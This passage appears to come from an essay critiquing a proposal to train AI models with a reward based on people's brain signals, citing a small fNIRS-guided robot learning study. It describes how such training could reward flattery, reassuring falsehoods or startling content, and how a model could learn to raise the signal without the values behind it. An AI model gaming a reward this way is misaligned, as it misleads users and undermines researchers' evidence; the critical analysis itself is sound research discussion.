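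A few small experiments have used brain signals in training. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated robots learned better when training used people's brain signals to adjust the estimated values of actions or the priority of past experiences. This suggests that noisy recordings can help a system learn a task. But fNIRS does not reach the deep brain regions involved in valuation, and the experiment did not test whether the robots came to share anyone's values.

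Even an accurate B would measure how much a person values an *answer* while reading it. Flattery and reassuring falsehoods may well score highly. Training on B would also make it harder to use brain activity as evidence afterwards, because a model could learn to produce answers that raise the signal without caring about any of the things that normally accompany it. Researchers would need to keep some people, choices and brain regions out of the training for a later test.

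The proposal also depends on the controls for salience and confidence. Donoso suggests recording novelty, salience and effort so that researchers can control for them. If B tracked salience instead of value, a positive α would reward the model for startling its readers, and a threat could receive as much reward as good news.
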